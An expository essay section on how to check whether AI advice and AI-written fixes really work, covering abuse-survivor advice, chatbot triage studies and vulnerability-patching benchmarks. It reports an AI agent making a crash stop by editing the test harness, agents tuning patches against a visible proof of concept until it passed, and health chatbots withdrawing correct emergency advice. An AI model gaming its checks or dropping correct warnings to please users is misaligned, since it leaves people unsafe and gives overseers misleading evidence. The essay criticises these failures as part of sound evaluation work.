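The second study covers a setting where a false fix can get someone hurt. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) looked at questions from people whose partners or former partners use technology to spy on, harass or control them. They collected questions from Reddit, Quora and earlier research, and chose 193 to cover 17 types of abuse and 28 means of carrying it out. Of these, 54 could have come from an abuser looking for tools, and the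 main ratings cover the other 139.

Experts rated 268 answers from four assistants: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two assistants for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth. The experts rated GPT-4o's answers to all 139 questions and each of the other assistants' answers to 43. They scored accuracy and completeness on three-point scales and marked each answer safe or unsafe.

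Of the 268 answers, 86% fell short on at least one criterion. The share with some inaccuracy ranged from 44% for GPT-4o to 62% for Ruth, and the share marked unsafe ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee. The specialist assistants did no better overall than the general ones. Answers were marked unsafe mostly because they left out a warning. The two most common omissions were advice not to tip off the abuser (88 times) and a warning that changes could make the abuse escalate (80 times).

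The accuracy ratings deserve some caution. Two experts scored the same 30 answers to check that they agreed, and both rated all 30 fully accurate, which shows little about how consistently they would recognise an inaccurate answer. The experts also judged single replies, whereas a real assistant could ask a follow-up question.

Much of the inaccurate advice was sensible advice for another problem:

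| Advice | Problem it was meant to solve | Why the problem could remain | Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a VPN | Spyware, hijacked accounts or online harassment | A VPN does nothing about any of them | 21 |
| Secure the Wi-Fi | Spyware, or an abuser who lives in the home | The abuser may share the network or already be inside the phone | 19 |
| Change passwords | Online harassment | The harasser doesn't need the victim's accounts | 16 |
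| Change passwords | Shared accounts | The abuser may control the account or the device | 11 |
| Sweep with a radio detector | Hidden recorders or trackers | These detectors are largely ineffective | 11 |

The detector is a case of probative blindness. A sweep that finds nothing will feel like proof that there is nothing to find.

Survivors could not easily supply the missing judgement. Prakash and colleagues showed answers to 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse, and asked how confident they would be in following the advice and how hard that would be. Average confidence was highest for Aimee, which also had the highest share of unsafe answers. Ratings did not differ detectably between answers the experts considered perfect and those they considered flawed. However, only 22 answers were perfect, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference, and participants were asked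 whether they could follow the advice, not whether it was correct. Some participants did see the danger the assistants had missed, and fear of escalation came up 72 times in their comments.

### A VPN against a stalker

Suppose a woman's former partner keeps turning up where she is and mentions things she has told friends only by text. She asks an assistant how to stop him spying on her phone, and it recommends a virtual private network (VPN). She installs one, and the app shows that it is connected.

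A VPN sends the phone's internet traffic through an encrypted connection to another company's server. It hides the phone's IP address, a number that can reveal a rough location, from the websites she visits. It also hides which sites she visits from whoever runs the local network. The VPN would help if he had been learning about her in one of these ways. But an IP address doesn't reveal the contents of a text message, so the advice doesn't account for one of the two things she noticed.

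| How he might know | What the VPN changes | What would reveal the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The phone's IP address | Hides it from websites | (The VPN addresses this threat) |
| Spyware on the phone | Nothing | He knows what was in a message she sent after installing the VPN |
| Her email or cloud password | Nothing | The account lists a signed-in device that isn't hers |
| Location sharing through an app or a shared phone plan | Nothing | The sharing is still switched on |
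| A tracker in her car | Nothing | He knows about a drive she took with the phone left at home |

The second row is the observation to write down in advance. Advisers at clinics for technology abuse treat an abuser's detailed knowledge of someone's phone activity as a possible sign of spyware. Prakash and colleagues recorded 21 answers that omitted this sign when they should have mentioned it. The assistants instead offered false signs, such as static during calls and odd pop-ups. A woman who relied on those would hear no static and conclude that her phone had no spyware.

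His silence would prove little, because he may still be watching and have learned to keep quiet about it. She also should not set a trap for him or start removing things to see how he reacts, since he might become violent or destroy evidence. It is safer to contact a domestic violence advocate or a technology clinic from a device he has never handled. They can plan for her safety before anyone changes a setting.

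Advice to factory-reset the phone can fail in the same way. A reset removes most spyware, but some can survive if someone has disabled the phone's built-in protections, and restoring apps from a backup can reinstall it. The experts counted 49 answers that should have mentioned the first risk and 33 that failed to explain how to use a backup safely.

### The man who replaced his salt

When health advice doesn't fit the problem, the harm can take months to appear. In 2025, the doctors Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk published the case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove table salt (sodium chloride) from his diet after reading about its dangers. He consulted ChatGPT, then bought sodium bromide online and used it instead for three months, according to a passage of their report quoted in 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*.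 He then arrived at an emergency department with hallucinations, claiming that his neighbour was poisoning him.

The man had bromism, a rare syndrome caused by long exposure to bromide, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. Doctors measured his bromide level at 1,700 milligrams per litre, when the normal maximum is 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital.

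The doctors never saw the chat. They think he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, but nobody can tell what he asked or what reply he got. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical processes, so the reply could have been correct about chemistry but dangerous as advice about food. We also can't tell from one case how often this happens.

The case does show how a poor standard can make advice appear to work. If his aim was to cut chloride from his diet, he succeeded every day for three months. A standard based on his health would have required him to check his health on a set date. He could have found out even sooner whether the advice fit by asking a pharmacist if the substance was safe to eat.

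### Chatbots that underrate emergencies

Many people ask a chatbot whether a symptom needs a doctor. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Under-triage, which means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, is a clear case of false assurance.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, in January 2026. Within weeks, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested it on 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends played the symptoms down. The service had to choose one of four levels of care, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), it chose a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours.

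That figure comes from only four cases, covering an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no errors of this kind in 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke. In the asthma case, it identified a warning sign in the test results but dismissed it because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences".

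Irrelevant good news could also remove a safeguard. In one case, a patient reported suicidal thoughts. All 16 versions without test results produced a banner linking to a crisis line. When the experimenters added normal blood results, which don't measure suicide risk, the banner appeared in none of the 16.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues did not retest ChatGPT Health but ran the basic version of each of the 60 cases on six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the four emergency cases 17% of the time. The rate was 50% when the experimenters reworded the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, and 21% when they kept the rewording but required a single letter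 as the answer.

Two AI judges scored all the free-text errors as advice to be seen within 24 to 48 hours. Most of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a reading was high or a symptom got worse. A physician who reviewed a sample disagreed with the original study's view that the asthma case was a clear emergency. So anyone who chose the scoring method after seeing the answers could have reported a rate of 17% or 50%, which is a good reason to choose it first. The experiment can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

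Conditional advice may be reasonable from a doctor who will hear back from the patient. A chatbot that gives the same advice leaves the patient to take the reading, understand it and act on it. A chatbot's advice can also get worse as the conversation continues. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests in which simulated patients talked to health chatbots over several turns. The chatbots, built for services in South Africa, Kenya and India, correctly identified emergencies and then withdrew the advice. Doing so would have improved their user satisfaction ratings. The developers fixed the problem before releasing the revised safety features or expanding services that were already running.

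Newer models have done better, though on different questions. In July 2026, Xiao and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 a set of 150 questions about breathing and lung problems, 50 of which described emergencies. The models answered in ordinary prose.

| Test | Model | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | 52% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, original prompt | Six models | 17% |
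| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, patient's wording, free answer | Six models | 50% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, patient's wording, one letter | Six models | 21% |
| Xiao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5 | 8% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% |
| | Grok 4.1 | 22% |

The rows don't form a trend, because the cases and scoring differ. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* is also fairly encouraging. The six models it tested chose the right level of care 89% of the time and generally recognised the cases that needed immediate attention. But 8% of emergencies is four patients out of fifty, and developers have released newer models since July. For someone with a frightening symptom, the safer standard is the one a doctor or an emergency line would use, because a chatbot that says the symptom can wait has not observed the patient.

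### Explanations, passages and full sources

Asking the assistant how sure it is may not help a doubtful user. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in about 96% of their ratings, including those for all 23 emergencies they under-triaged.

Asking for an explanation can make matters worse. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed each of 162 people 15 AI answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third saw an AI explanation of the answer.

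| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or confidence, and the danger appears only in the wrong answers. If *y* is the share of wrong answers that people rejected, then accuracy minus acceptance equals 0.6*y* − 0.3, which gives the calculated figures in the fourth row. People with the explanation missed more than half of the errors and also trusted the AI more.

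The experiment put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues asked the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check it. A model told to look for faults might have helped more. For answers that combined several facts, people did somewhat better with the full article than with the passages, although the difference could be due to chance.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call the missing quality "error verifiability": how well the reasons a model gives help a reader tell whether its answer is right. To measure it, they first have a reader judge each answer without the reasons. This sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right or wrong and whether the reader judged it correctly. They then find the share of correct judgements in each group when a reader also sees the reasons,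 and average the four shares with equal weight:

*v*<sub>bal</sub> = (*v*<sub>TP</sub> + *v*<sub>FN</sub> + *v*<sub>TN</sub> + *v*<sub>FP</sub>) / 4

The first two terms cover right answers that the reader at first accepted (TP) or rejected (FN), and the last two cover wrong answers that the reader at first rejected (TN) or accepted (FP). If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts everything will also be right 90% of the time but will score only 0.5 here, the same as guessing. A simpler average, over right and wrong answers only, shows the same effect in the wildlife experiment, at about 82% for the full article, 82% for the passages and 69% for the explanation.

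In a small trial, 19 students judged answers to competition maths problems correctly 84% of the time without the model's reasoning and 81% with it. Zhu and colleagues used AI models as readers for the larger comparisons, but these agreed only moderately with the students. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower verifiability, mainly because their wrong answers came with more convincing reasons. Rewriting the reasons in a clearer style or a less certain tone did not consistently help. New information did help, both when maths answers were compared with other attempts at the same problem and when a stronger model checked each claim in answers to factual questions.

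A user can apply this by asking the AI for its source instead of its reasoning, then opening the source. The source should match the product, the version and the date, and if the answer has several parts, the user should read more than the quoted passage. Even a perfect source settles only the general claim. The VPN company's manual may accurately describe what a VPN does, but the woman can't learn from it how her former partner knows where she is.

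## Testing the fix by running it

The most direct way to check whether the advice worked is to try to make the problem happen again. Most of the evidence on this comes from software security, where researchers can attack a repaired program as often as they like, but the same steps work on a leaking kitchen sink. Suppose water keeps collecting in the cupboard under the sink, and an assistant tells the owner to tighten a nut on the drain pipe.

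| Step | Under the sink | False fix it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproduce the failure | Put a dry paper towel under the pipe and run the tap until the towel gets wet | Any change at all, if the towel would have stayed dry anyway |
| 2. Apply the change and nothing else | Tighten the nut and leave the towel where it was | A change to the test, such as moving the towel away from the drip |
| 3. Repeat the same trigger | Run the tap again, as hard and for as long as before | A change that does nothing |
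| 4. Try variants of the trigger | Run hot water, then fill the basin and let it empty all at once | A change that stops the leak only when the flow is gentle |
| 5. Check normal use | See that the basin still drains at its usual speed | So much sealant in the joint that the water barely gets through |
| 6. Undo the change | Loosen the nut and see whether the towel gets wet | A leak that stopped for another reason, such as food blocking the gap |

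The owner then tightens the nut again and runs the tap once more, because undoing the change has brought the leak back.

### The same steps in software

In software, the trigger is often a proof of concept (PoC), an input or script that demonstrates a vulnerability, such as a malformed image that crashes the program that opens it. Running the PoC before the repair shows that the test can detect the problem.

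Making only one change matters because a change to the test can look like a repair. *CodeMechanic* (Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files) that tried to patch a memory error in a video decoder by editing the small driver program that feeds it test inputs. The input that had triggered the failure no longer did, but the decoder was as vulnerable as before. People do this too. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a change to the Skia graphics library that a public dataset lists as the fix for a memory error, although it only altered the format of the test inputs. Whoever checks a repair should keep a copy of the triggering input and the test set-up that the AI can't edit.

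Some failures are intermittent, so one run without a failure is weak evidence that a fix works. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, run each proof of concept (PoC) ten times on the patched program and reject the patch if any run crashes. A PoC also reaches a fault in only one way, and an attacker can look for others. Testers can find some of them first by fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered inputs and recording which ones crash it.

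Le and colleagues show why a fix needs a separate test of normal use. PHP, a language for building websites, has a function called range() that lists the values between two endpoints. It crashed when one endpoint was a number and the other an empty list, because the code treated the pair as text. PHP's developers corrected the condition that decides when to treat the endpoints as text. A more defensive patch leaves that condition alone and returns an error if either endpoint isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests. But PHP is supposed to accept a number paired with a numeral in quotation marks, and the defensive patch rejects that pair. Only a test that the developers added with their fix distinguishes the two patches.

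*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds and patches vulnerabilities, with the undo step built in. The attack must fail on the patched program and succeed again after the system removes the patch. The second result rules out a broken build or test environment as the reason the attack failed. A program that doesn't start, for example, can't crash on a malformed image, even if it is still vulnerable.

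Undoing a fix can expose a coincidence, but not a suppressed symptom. If the owner of the chirping smoke alarm takes out the battery and then puts it back, the chirping stops and starts again. This proves that removing the battery caused the silence, but an alarm with no battery is no help in a fire. Catching this kind of false fix requires testing variants and normal use.

Testers should undo a security patch only on a copy of the system, because removing it from a live server exposes the server to attack again. Even on a copy, they can't undo a change that deleted something nobody backed up.

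### If the failure won't come back

Sometimes the tester can't reproduce the failure even before the repair, so a clean result afterwards doesn't show whether the repair worked. Wu and colleagues' system distinguishes "not exploitable" from "could not be tested", and anyone who signs off a repair needs to do the same, counting "I haven't seen the leak since" as "could not be tested".

Before using that label, a tester who sees no failure should repeat the trigger, restore the conditions under which the failure first appeared (the same version, settings and load), and ask whether the test would reveal the failure at all. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams built systems to find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. One planted fault, in a core component of many Linux systems, caused a crash only on the second run. *SoK*, a review of the competition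 by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), reports that the organisers ran triggers 100 times by default, but some competing systems ran theirs once, got no crash and discarded a valid proof of concept. Another fault showed up only under a different error detector from the usual one.

If the failure still doesn't appear, the problem stays open. The owner can leave a dry towel under the pipe for a month, and a software team can log more detail so that the next failure leaves a trace. Either can also make the suggested change as a precaution, as long as nobody records it as a fix.

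Other failures are too dangerous to reproduce, such as a fire to test a smoke alarm or an asthma attack to test an inhaler. A safe substitute usually tests less. Pressing the button on a smoke alarm confirms that the battery and horn work, but may not confirm that smoke can reach the sensor through ten years of dust.

### The mruby example

Shen and colleagues describe a real fault that shows how a patch can pass the most obvious test and fail the others. The fault, catalogued as CVE-2022-1276, affected mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. In mruby, a compiler translates a program into simpler instructions, which a virtual machine then carries out.

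The compiler and the virtual machine share a convention for passing values to a function. The compiler passes up to 14 values one by one, but packs 15 or more into a single list. The virtual machine checks the number of values to decide which arrangement to use.

The fault was in the compiler. For one kind of assignment, it should have started packing values into a list at 13 ordinary values, because two more always came with them, for a total of 15. A later check used 14 instead, so the compiler passed 15 loose values. The virtual machine treats a count of 15 as the sign of a packed list, so it handled the first value as that list and read memory it should not have read.

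The crash report pointed to the virtual machine because the bad read happened there. The developers corrected the packing condition in the compiler. The AI agent instead added a check where the virtual machine crashed, to confirm that the first value was a list.

| Test | Result for the agent's patch |
|---|---|
| The supplied PoC | Passes. The first value isn't a list, so the new check stops the bad read. |
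| A variant that uses another function | Fails. Other routines that read values have no such check, and a similar assignment to an array still causes the bad read. |
| An input that never crashed | Fails. If the first value happens to be a list, the new check lets it through, and the program uses that list's contents in place of all 15 values. |
| Undoing the patch | Passes. The crash comes back. |

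Before the patch, the fault sometimes caused a crash. It now produces the wrong answers on the third row without crashing, which makes it harder to notice.

### What PatchBench measured

Shen and colleagues had reason to think the mruby patch was typical. On an earlier set of 300 tasks, the agent Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% when the only test was the supplied PoC. In 92 of those tasks, the developers had fixed the bug outside the functions listed in the crash report. For those tasks, 64% of the agent's patches changed a listed function and still passed the PoC.

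Shen and colleagues built PatchBench from cases like these. It has 213 tasks from 32 projects written in C or C++, and in every task the true fix lies outside the crash trace, the list of functions that were running when the program crashed. To stop agents from reciting fixes seen in training, the researchers moved each old vulnerability into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it. Each agent got the program, the crash report, the PoC, a command for running the PoC, and instructions to fix the root cause without breaking anything.

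After each attempt, fuzzing supplied harmless inputs and other inputs that triggered the same fault, typically a few dozen per vulnerability. A patch had to stop every crash, pass the project's own tests, and give the same output on the harmless inputs as a reference patch that Shen and colleagues had checked by hand. Eleven agents took part. The table shows the top three, two others and the average. The last column is calculated from the others.

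| Agent and model | Stopped the supplied PoC | Stopped the variants too | Also kept normal behaviour | Share of PoC-stopping patches that failed a later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 82% | 59% | 39% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 81% | 58% | 41% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 76% | 57% | 42% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96% | 70% | 42% | 56% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78% | 61% | 44% | 43% |
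| Average of all 11 | 83% | 66% | 45% | 45% |

GPT-5 solved slightly fewer tasks than Gemini 3.5 Flash and produced many more patches that only looked right, but someone comparing the two by the supplied PoC would rate GPT-5 much higher.

About half of Codex's failures after a passed PoC (41 of 81) were local guards like the one in mruby. Other patches removed a feature along with the fault. One agent stopped an overflow in a network-monitoring program by deleting the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections. All the patches in the last column looked finished to anyone who ran only the PoC, but some closed the vulnerability and broke something else, so not all are false fixes in the strict sense.

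Comparing outputs caught errors that the other checks missed. Shen and colleagues read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and found that none had fixed the vulnerability. Giving Codex a larger budget helped little. It solved 59.2% of the tasks with five dollars per task, 61.5% with fifteen, and no more with twenty-five.

These percentages come from tasks chosen to mislead anyone who starts from the crash report, so they don't estimate how often AI patches fail in general. Le and colleagues used a more ordinary collection, 112 past bugs from 84 projects, and ran the tests that the original developers had written for their own fixes. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the newest of three Claude models stopped the crash about 90% of the time and passed the developers' tests about 61% of the time, so about a third of its crash-stopping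 patches failed. That share is not far below PatchBench's figures for the top agents. However, a patch can fail a developer's test because it made a different design choice, as with range() in PHP, so probably fewer than a third of these patches left the vulnerability open.

The full set of checks also has gaps. Shen and colleagues read through patches that had passed every check and found that about 7% of those from Codex left part of the root cause in place. Fuzzing had not reached the inputs that would have revealed it.

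### The AI Cyber Challenge and a rerun

In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked on vulnerabilities that experts had planted in widely used open-source software. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how hard these were, so they later gave all 63 to two simpler tools. Claude Code is a general coding agent, which they ran with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and MultiRetrieval is a basic agent that searches the code and writes a patch.

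Each patch had to build, stop the proof-of-concept exploit and pass the project's functional tests, which check that the program still does its job. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%). For faults that made a program loop forever, the tools often capped the number of iterations without fixing the cause. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

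The more accurate finalists got 16–21% of their patches wrong. They tended to test against several PoCs, fuzz the patched program or use a model to criticise the patch. The competition didn't isolate the effect of any of these methods, and the teams also differed in many other ways.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. The team, which had won the competition, used the same 63 vulnerabilities to test ten combinations of agent and model from February 2026, and reviewed the results by hand. Claude Code with the 2025 model had correctly fixed 33 (52%). The best combinations in 2026 fixed about 45 (71%), and the weakest about 36 (57%). Among patches that passed every automatic check, about 20% to 40% were wrong, depending on the combination.

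The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Each combination ran only once, and the best of ten single runs will be partly lucky. On the other hand, the 2025 model had more chances, with three runs at each vulnerability. Le and colleagues saw less progress by their own measure. Newer models became much better at stopping crashes but only slightly better at passing the developers' tests. AI developers have released stronger models since these experiments.

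Team Atlanta sorted its 145 wrong patches by cause, with some patches listed under two causes. It didn't record which further test would have caught each patch, so the last column is inferred from the team's descriptions.

| What was wrong | Count | Example | Step most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 | A correct new check also makes the function stop early and skip later work | Normal use |
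| Treated the symptom | 38 | The patch enlarges a memory area when the real error is a miscalculated size | Variants |
| Guard too weak | 28 | A new limit on memory requests still allows huge ones | Variants, especially extreme ones |
| Trusted the wrong value | 15 | The patch relies on a length that the attacker supplies | A variant that lies about its length |
| Wrong kind of protection | 15 | The patch permits certain kinds of remote lookup when the safe course is to turn the feature off | Review by someone who knows the feature |
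| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | The patch is reasonable but imperfect | None |

The largest group passed the functional tests but still changed how the program behaves. Passing is therefore evidence only about what the tests cover, and before relying on it someone should check that the tests exercise the part of the program that the patch changed.

### When functional tests are missing

PatchIsland, the patch-writing part of Team Atlanta's competition entry, gives an idea of what happens without such tests. The organisers had prepared functional tests for the vulnerabilities they planted. The team's system also found unplanned vulnerabilities, including accidental faults and real, previously unknown ones, for which it had no well-designed tests. In *PATCHISLAND*, Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) reviewed both groups after the final.

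| | Vulnerabilities with good functional tests | Vulnerabilities without them |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible patches | 28, for 33 vulnerabilities | 14 |
| Correct | 27 | 4 |
| Plausible but wrong | 1 | 10 |

A plausible patch passes the available checks but may not be correct. Kim and colleagues give the error rates as 1 of 33 and 10 of 14, but the first is a share of vulnerabilities and the second is a share of patches. Counting patches in both groups gives 1 of 28 (4%) and 10 of 14 (71%).

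One of the wrong patches was for a Java program that crashed while reading malformed data. The patch wrapped the call in code that catches the error and returns nothing. This stopped the crash but didn't fix the faulty reader. A functional test using awkward but valid data might have exposed the fault, but only if it affected such data.

Kim and colleagues put the difference down to the missing tests. They are probably right in part, but the comparison isn't an experiment. The unplanned vulnerabilities may have been harder to fix, and 14 patches is a small sample. Good tests can't be the whole explanation, because patches from Claude Code and MultiRetrieval also went through the organisers' functional tests, and experts still rejected 38–46% of those that passed. PatchIsland ran several agents and gave priority to those that had produced correct patches during development, which may have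 mattered as much as the tests.

The review, the rerun and the PatchIsland analysis also involve some of the same people and vulnerabilities, so they aren't three independent findings. PatchBench and the study by Le and colleagues come from other universities, use other bugs and support the same conclusion.

### Fix or mitigation

An incomplete patch can be a good mitigation, meaning a measure that reduces exposure to a problem without removing its root cause, if everybody knows that is what it is. Le and colleagues are therefore too strict, as a general rule, when they write that a patch that stops the PoC from working but damages the feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all" because it gives false assurance and hides the vulnerability.

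Zheng and colleagues designed CodeMechanic to produce such patches. Before a program reads or writes memory at a dangerous spot, the added code checks whether the address is within the intended area and shuts the program down if it isn't. An attacker who might have taken over the computer can then only crash the program, and the developers have time to find the cause. This guard sits at the crash site, like the agent's patch to mruby, but it ends the program instead of letting it continue with bad data, and Zheng and colleagues call it temporary.

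*SoK*, a review of automated vulnerability repair by Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), also found that plausible patches from one family of older tools didn't fix the vulnerabilities but could help developers fix them. A developer who knows that a patch is incomplete can still learn from where the tool put it and what it blocks.

Whether an incomplete patch does more good than harm depends largely on how long it delays the proper fix. Suppose the proper fix would take 30 days, and the patch blocks 80% of attacks in the meantime. If the team keeps working on the fix, its exposure over the 30 days equals six days without protection. If the team mistakes the patch for the fix and stops work, exposure keeps growing by one unprotected day every five days and reaches 30 after 150 days. From then on, the team would have been safer with no patch and a proper fix on day 30. This assumes that attacks arrive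 at a steady rate and that attackers don't adapt. They may look for a way round the patch, which would bring the break-even date forward.

The label should therefore say what the measure blocks, what it leaves open, who will make the proper repair and by when. It should also say that the measure is not itself a repair, because a few lines of code that stop a crash look like one. The mitigation also needs its own tests, against the supplied trigger and some variants, and someone has to decide whether its side effects are acceptable. Shutting down, for example, is reasonable for a program that converts pictures but could be dangerous for one that runs a ventilator.

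### When nobody has specified the right behaviour

Every step so far assumes that someone can recognise a wrong result. That is easy with crashes and wet towels, but for other problems the test may run perfectly without anyone being able to tell whether it passed.

*Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* (Saxe, 2026) gives the example of a program that displays patients' medical records. The rule may be that only doctors who are US citizens can see the records, while the program also lets in nurse practitioners who are citizens. If the rule appears nowhere in the program, an AI that reads the code can't tell whether the nurse practitioners' access is a security hole or a feature. A tester can log in as a nurse practitioner, see the record open every time, and still not know whether to report a fault. If an assistant then "fixes" the access by removing it, tests could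 confirm that the change works as described even if nurse practitioners need those records.

PatchBench avoided this difficulty because Shen and colleagues had a checked reference patch for every task. They acknowledge that nobody has one for a real repair, and suggest comparing the program's output before and after the patch instead. That comparison shows every difference the test inputs trigger, but not which ones were intended. In the mruby case, the old output was wrong for some inputs that never crashed. A correct patch changes that output, so a tester who required identical output would reject the patch.

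The missing information has to come from someone with the authority to decide. For the medical records, that is whoever sets the hospital's access policy, and Saxe notes that the policy may not exist until someone makes it. Before running the test, the tester should ask that person about a concrete case (a nurse practitioner who is a citizen opens a patient's record) and write down the answer as part of the standard. If nobody will decide, the tester can still report what the change does, but should leave open whether it solved the problem.

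## How much a clean result proves

A clean result is a test or a period of monitoring in which the problem doesn't appear. False fixes also produce clean results, and the more often they do, the less a clean result proves.

### The chance that a fix is real

Let π be the chance that a fix is real before anyone tests it, *s* the chance that a real fix passes the test, and *f* the chance that a false fix passes. (In the first section, *f* stood for the share of advice that leads to a false fix.) Out of all fixes, a share π*s* are real and pass, and a share (1 − π)*f* are false and pass. The chance that a fix is real, given that it passed, is therefore

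π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

A pass multiplies the odds that the fix is real by *s*/*f*, where *s* is the chance that a real fix passes the test and *f* is the chance that a false one does. Most sensible tests pass nearly every real fix, so *s* is already close to 1 and has little room to improve. Raising *s* from 90% to 100% multiplies the odds by only 1.1, while cutting *f* from 90% to 10% multiplies them by nine. Checking a smoke alarm by listening for silence leaves the odds unchanged, because working and broken alarms are both silent and so *s* and *f* are both 1.

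The PatchBench results from the previous section give real values for *s* and *f*. On average, the top three agents Shen and colleagues tested solved 58% of the tasks. Their patches stopped the supplied PoC in 98% of tasks, and stopped both the PoC and every variant in 80%. A correct patch passes both tests by definition, so *s* is 1. Of the 42% of attempts that were not correct, about 94% stopped the supplied PoC, so *f* is about 94%. Testing the variants as well lowers *f* to about 51%.

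The table applies these two values of *f* to different starting points.

| Chance that the patch is correct before testing | After it stops the supplied PoC | After it stops the variants too |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 33% |
| 50% | 51% | 66% |
| 58% (the top three agents) | 59% | 73% |
| 90% | 91% | 95% |

Stopping the supplied PoC adds about one percentage point. The agents could run that PoC while they worked and revise the patch until it passed, which probably explains why it separates good patches from bad ones so poorly. The agents never saw the variants. Anyone who lets an assistant run the acceptance test should keep back another test that the assistant can't see.

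The value of *f* also depends on who or what made the fix. RoboDuck, one of the systems built for the AI Cyber Challenge, solved 30% of the tasks, but only about 24% of its failures passed the supplied PoC, partly because it can end a run without producing a patch. As a result, 64% of its passing patches were correct, about the same as the 61% for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved twice as many tasks.

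A second test can raise the odds further, but the size of the increase depends on whether the two tests miss the same errors, which the next section discusses.

### Problems that come and go

When a fault is intermittent, even ten clean runs can be weak evidence that a fix worked. Suppose a fault appears in 1 run in 20 and the supposed fix does nothing. Ten runs in a row will still be clean about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Someone who initially gave the fix a 50% chance of working should therefore be only about 63% confident in it after ten clean runs.

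To find how many runs are enough, let *p* be the share of runs in which the fault appears without a fix. The chance of *n* clean runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which plays the part of *f*. Setting it equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a fault that appears in 1 run in 20, this is 58.4, so the tester needs 59 clean runs.

| Fault appears in | Chance of ten clean runs with no fix | Clean runs needed to bring that chance below 5% |
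|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 2 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 1 run in 5 | 11% | 14 |
| 1 run in 20 | 60% | 59 |
| 1 run in 100 | 90% | 299 |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 99% | 2,995 |

The last column is close to 3/*p* because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. The same shortcut works for faults that occur at random times. If a router drops its connection about once every ten days, the owner should wait 30 days, three times the average gap.

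Medical researchers use this "rule of three" in reverse. For samples larger than 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if none of *n* patients in a trial has a certain side effect, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). By this formula, a fault could appear in up to 26% of runs after ten clean ones, and in up to 3% after a hundred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also considers how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, since patients can suffer harm that nobody records. Similarly, a homeowner who never opens the cupboard under the sink could miss a leak there.

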